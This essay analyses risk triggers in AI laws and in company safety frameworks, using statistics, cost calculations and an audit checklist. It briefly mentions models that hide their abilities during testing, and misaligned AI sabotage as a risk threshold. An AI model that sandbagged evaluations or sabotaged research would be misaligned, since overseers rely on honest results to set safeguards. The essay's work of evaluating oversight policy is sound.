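The laws use training compute as the trigger, mainly to decide who must assess and report risks. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers can show they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires a written safety framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

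California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Those larger developers must publish a framework and can be liable for up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. New York's RAISE Act has a similar compute threshold but doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. Both laws address catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

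Both states leave companies to decide how capable a model must be before it needs particular safeguards. SB 53 penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises less is harder to fine.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has been in effect since July and has four thresholds.

| Threshold | When a model or system reaches it | Anthropic's own plan |
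|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | It significantly helps people with a basic technical background | Keep filters, vetted access and security at least as strong as now |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | It can replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection |
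| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | It could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Report on its abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
| Automated research | It can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Log and analyse all critical development work, and pursue ambitious security research |

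Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues found that the 2025 version postponed defining one and that the February 2026 rewrite dropped the cyber category. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking ability, but the policy doesn't require it to act on any result, although tests show that hacking has recently improved faster than other abilities.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. It now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It argues that if one careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

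Anthropic can still stop voluntarily. On November 30, 2026, it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a delay in training.

The automated-research threshold depends on the speed of progress rather than its level. If effective computing (hardware and methods combined) normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the speed means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain. Anthropic can also treat the threshold as met when it only expects a doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this in a securities filing on November 10, based on future models and the overall rate of progress. One day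 earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

Acting on a forecast gives more warning than relying on benchmark trends, which show a speed-up only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic hasn't disclosed which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects. Past acceleration is also hard to judge. METR calculated from Anthropic's unredacted August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of two. METR thought the threshold might already have been crossed by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't been.

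#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to receive that rating, which means stronger safeguards. The framework's wording dates from April 2025, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was preparing a new version in August. The Google DeepMind wording discussed here comes from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

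### Capability wording and outcome wording

OpenAI rates a model High for cyber if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model reaches Google DeepMind's cyber level if it provides enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues call OpenAI's wording capability-based and DeepMind's outcome-based, and point out that a model can reach the first level without reaching the second.

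Suppose a model can automate attacks on well-defended company networks. If anybody can use it, it probably reaches both OpenAI's level and DeepMind's. If only 50 vetted security firms can use it, or if defenders have already fixed most of the flaws it can find, it still reaches OpenAI's level but perhaps not DeepMind's.

A risk trigger worded in terms of outcomes is closer to what people care about, but it can become circular. A developer might argue that its safeguards keep expected harm low, so the model hasn't reached the trigger for requiring them. To avoid this, the developer should estimate harm without safeguards to decide whether the model needs them, then with safeguards to decide whether they are good enough.

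Both kinds of wording need a baseline. DeepMind compares against a world without generative AI, while OpenAI doesn't specify a comparison for its cyber levels. If developers compare each model only with the one before, they can miss a gradual increase in danger. Ten successive 10% increases would multiply harm by 2.6 without ever setting off a trigger set at a 20% rise over the previous model. Stelling and colleagues raise a related concern that standards could weaken together if developers measure their risk relative to competitors.

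They also found that none of the 12 company frameworks they examined scored even 25% on defining how much risk is acceptable. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and a company that combined the best practice from each framework would have scored 54%. These scores measure what companies had written down by 2025, against standards borrowed partly from aviation and nuclear power, not how carefully the companies behave.

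### From wording to a test result

Anterola and colleagues propose a more precise trigger for cyber risk. A model reaches the lowest level if it can complete The Last Ones at all in a preset number of runs, with 100 million tokens per run. To prevent one lucky run from setting off the trigger, they require the lower end of an exact confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero.

Requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero doesn't work as a safeguard, because any success puts it above zero. With one success in ten runs it is about 0.25%, so one lucky run is still enough to set off the trigger. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of setting it off in ten runs and a 92% chance in 50. It is therefore essential to fix the number of runs in advance, and a developer shouldn't choose it.

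Someone who wants to rule out danger should look at the upper end instead. If a model fails all ten runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. It would have to fail 59 runs in a row before a tester could be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

### The case against capability triggers, and the reply

Critics object that test scores are only proxies for danger. In Amazon's study of attack plans, for example, excellent chemical instructions gave people no material uplift over a search engine. Evidence is also scarcest for models near a trigger. There are only a few of them, their scores are similar, which causes range restriction, and they are too new to have a record of harm. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold therefore takes judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out an earlier research threshold was becoming harder and required assessments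 "more subjective than we would like".

A high score also doesn't show that a model will cause harm. Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, and a test flags 95% of the dangerous models but also 20% of the safe ones. Only one in five flagged models would then be dangerous, so if the trigger leads to a ban, four in five bans would be mistakes.

The main reply is that data on harm arrive too late. Stelling and colleagues note that other high-risk industries improved safety by learning from accidents, which is a poor approach when one accident could be irreversible. A developer can respond to a false alarm by running a better test, so the usual result is a delay.

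The other reply is that a low score can be much more informative than a high one. In the same example, a model that scores low has only a 0.3% chance of being dangerous, down from 5%. This holds only if the test measures something attackers need and the testers try hard to get the model to succeed. If the test misses half of the dangerous models, because the testing is poor or the models hide their abilities, a model that scores low has a 3.2% chance of being dangerous, about ten times as high.

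*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis posted on LessWrong, questions the limit on the model's resources in one of Anthropic's biology tests, which involved modeling and designing RNA sequences. The reviewers estimated that human participants had two to ten times the resources of the model, which was limited to a million tokens. They recommend showing how the score changes with a higher token limit. If the score is still rising at the limit, the test hasn't measured the model's full ability.

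I'd put the strongest version of the defence more narrowly than its supporters do.

Capability tests are a good way to identify models too weak to be dangerous, and a reasonable way to decide which of the others need closer study. They are a poor way to estimate how much damage a model above the threshold will do.

### Anthropic's judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2

Several models have been close calls under the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". In November 2026, it decided that Mythos 5.2 also fell short.

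In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main evidence. Teams used the model on stand-in projects, including one on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

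Time saved rose by almost 80%, while feasibility stayed low. Feasibility is the more relevant measure because CB-2 is about replacing a rare specialist, whose judgment is scarce. The low feasibility therefore supports Anthropic's decision. The 15-day figure is also the graders' estimate, which is weaker evidence than results from a comparison group working without the model.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. He asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold. His worry is reasonable, because if poor judgment is the weakest step in the chain, a model with better judgment could suddenly be much more dangerous.

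The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about that model but criticised the evidence. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the key exercises, with only three assessing chemical weapons, and Anthropic disclosed no outside check. Agreement from commentators adds little confidence here because they all rely on the results Anthropic chose to publish.

Anthropic explained in 2024 that it doesn't choose its tests years ahead because its best tests change often and predefined ones can miss new risks or cause false alarms. But it could choose them for one model at a time. Before testing the next model, for example, it could announce that a feasibility score of 5 from two independent graders would count as crossing CB-2 unless Anthropic published a reason why not.

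A late decision that a model has reached CB-2 would matter less than one might expect of a threshold, because Anthropic already applies its CB-1 protections to these models and plans to extend much the same protections at CB-2. The difference in protections is larger under its industry-wide recommendations, which call for security that can withstand well-resourced attackers.

### When safeguards are worth their cost

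Suppose a set of safeguards costs $50 million and would prevent 60% of a possible $1 billion loss. If p is the probability of that loss without safeguards, they save p × $600 million on average. They are worth buying when:

p > 50 / 600 = 8.3%

The break-even probability depends heavily on the inputs. It falls to 0.83% if the loss would be $10 billion. If the safeguards instead cost $200 million, it rises to 33%. Safeguard costs can be substantial. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%.

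The result also depends on who bears the loss. A developer that would bear only a tenth of it saves p × $60 million, so the safeguards are worth their cost to the developer only if p is above 83%. This is a good reason not to leave the calculation entirely to developers.

#### Adding doubt about a plateau

Suppose the previous model carried a 5% chance of the loss. If danger has reached a plateau, the new model also carries 5%. If danger is still rising, it carries 15%. With q as the probability of a plateau, the overall chance is:

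p = 5% × q + 15% × (1 − q)

This is above 8.3% as long as q is below two-thirds, so someone who thinks a plateau is slightly more likely than not should still adopt the safeguards. If the plateau were at 10% instead of 5%, the safeguards would be worth adopting for any value of q. Doubt about a plateau affects the decision only when the break-even point lies between the two possible levels of danger.

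The same calculation gives the value of a trial. If q is 50%, p is 10%, and buying the safeguards gains $10 million on average. With a perfect trial, the developer would buy them only if there is no plateau, gaining $40 million half the time, or $20 million on average. The trial is therefore worth up to $10 million, several times the $1.9 million cost of the laboratory trial with 153 novices.

Real trials make mistakes. The table assumes a 5% chance of a false alarm when danger has levelled off.

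| Chance that the trial detects a real rise | Probability of the loss if the trial finds nothing | Best decision if it finds nothing | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | Skip the safeguards | $9.5 million |
| 80% | 6.7% | Skip the safeguards | $5.5 million |
| 36% | 9.0% | Buy them anyway | Nothing |

The last row uses the laboratory trial's actual chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. That chance is so low that even a null result would leave the probability above 8.3%, so the trial can't justify removing the safeguards.

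### Predicting uplift from cheap tests

Nobody can run a full trial for every new model. One proposal is to run trials on a few models, measure how well quicker tests predict the results, and use those tests between trials. Righetti similarly suggests running trials about twice a year to check the quicker benchmarks.

Suppose researchers have run the same trial with four models. Uplift is the increase in the share of novices who complete a task.

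| Model | Score on the cheap test | Uplift in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2 points |
| B | 50 | 5 points |
| C | 60 | 7 points |
| D | 70 | 12 points |

The best-fitting straight line rises by 0.32 points of uplift for each point on the test. For a new model that scores 80, it predicts an uplift of 14.5 points. Because the line is fitted to only four models, the 95% prediction interval is wide, from about 8 to 21 points. If the trigger is an uplift of 10 points, the developer should add safeguards now because the best estimate is above the trigger. The developer should also run a spot-check trial because the interval includes values below the trigger.

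The spot check also tests the prediction method. If uplift in the trial is 15 points, researchers can add the result as a fifth row and narrow the interval. If it is 3 points, the old line is no longer safe to use, because uplift may have levelled off or the new model may have learned the test without getting better at helping people.

Researchers should run some spot checks on models that the screening test has cleared. If they only run trials on high scorers, they will miss dangerous models with low scores, and the selection can distort the estimated relationship between scores and danger, as in collider bias.

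Researchers also need to choose the cheap test before they see the trial results. Among 40 tests unrelated to uplift, about one will correlate with it above 0.95 across four models by chance. A test of how well people do with the model's help is a better candidate than a test of the model working alone, since novices often use only part of what a model can do.

### Checklist for auditing a trigger

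1. Write down the harm, who would cause it and what they lack today. If the trigger measures something they already have, it is the wrong trigger.
2. Identify what the trigger measures and list every assumption between that measure and the harm. Mark which ones rest on data and which on judgment.
3. Check the baseline. The comparison should be with a fixed alternative, such as the internet alone, and not only with the previous model or a competitor's.
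4. Check that the test can still separate the newest models, and that the rules fix its version, budget and number of runs before anyone sees the results.
5. Look for signs that testers got less than the model's best performance, such as a score that is still rising at the budget limit or safeguards that were left on.
6. Ask what a pass rules out. Calculate the highest success rate, or the largest uplift, that is still consistent with the results.
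7. Compare the cheap test's predictions with past uplift trials. Order a spot-check trial when the prediction interval includes the trigger, and occasionally for a model that passed easily.
8. Redo the cost calculation with and without a plateau. If the decision is the same in both cases, don't delay it for more research on the curve.
9. Check what happens when the trigger fires, who decides, and whether the safeguards work. For a claim that limited access keeps harm low, Anterola and colleagues would want data on how often vetting fails, how often users get past monitoring, and how well the developer protects the model from theft.
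10. Find out whether outsiders saw the unpublished evidence. Anthropic's policy requires an external review when a model has passed its automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. It also requires one whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the bodies that oversee the company, asks for it, though that review may stay private. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.
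11. Set a date for the next audit, and bring it forward if a new model, a cheaper way to run old ones or a serious incident changes any of the answers.
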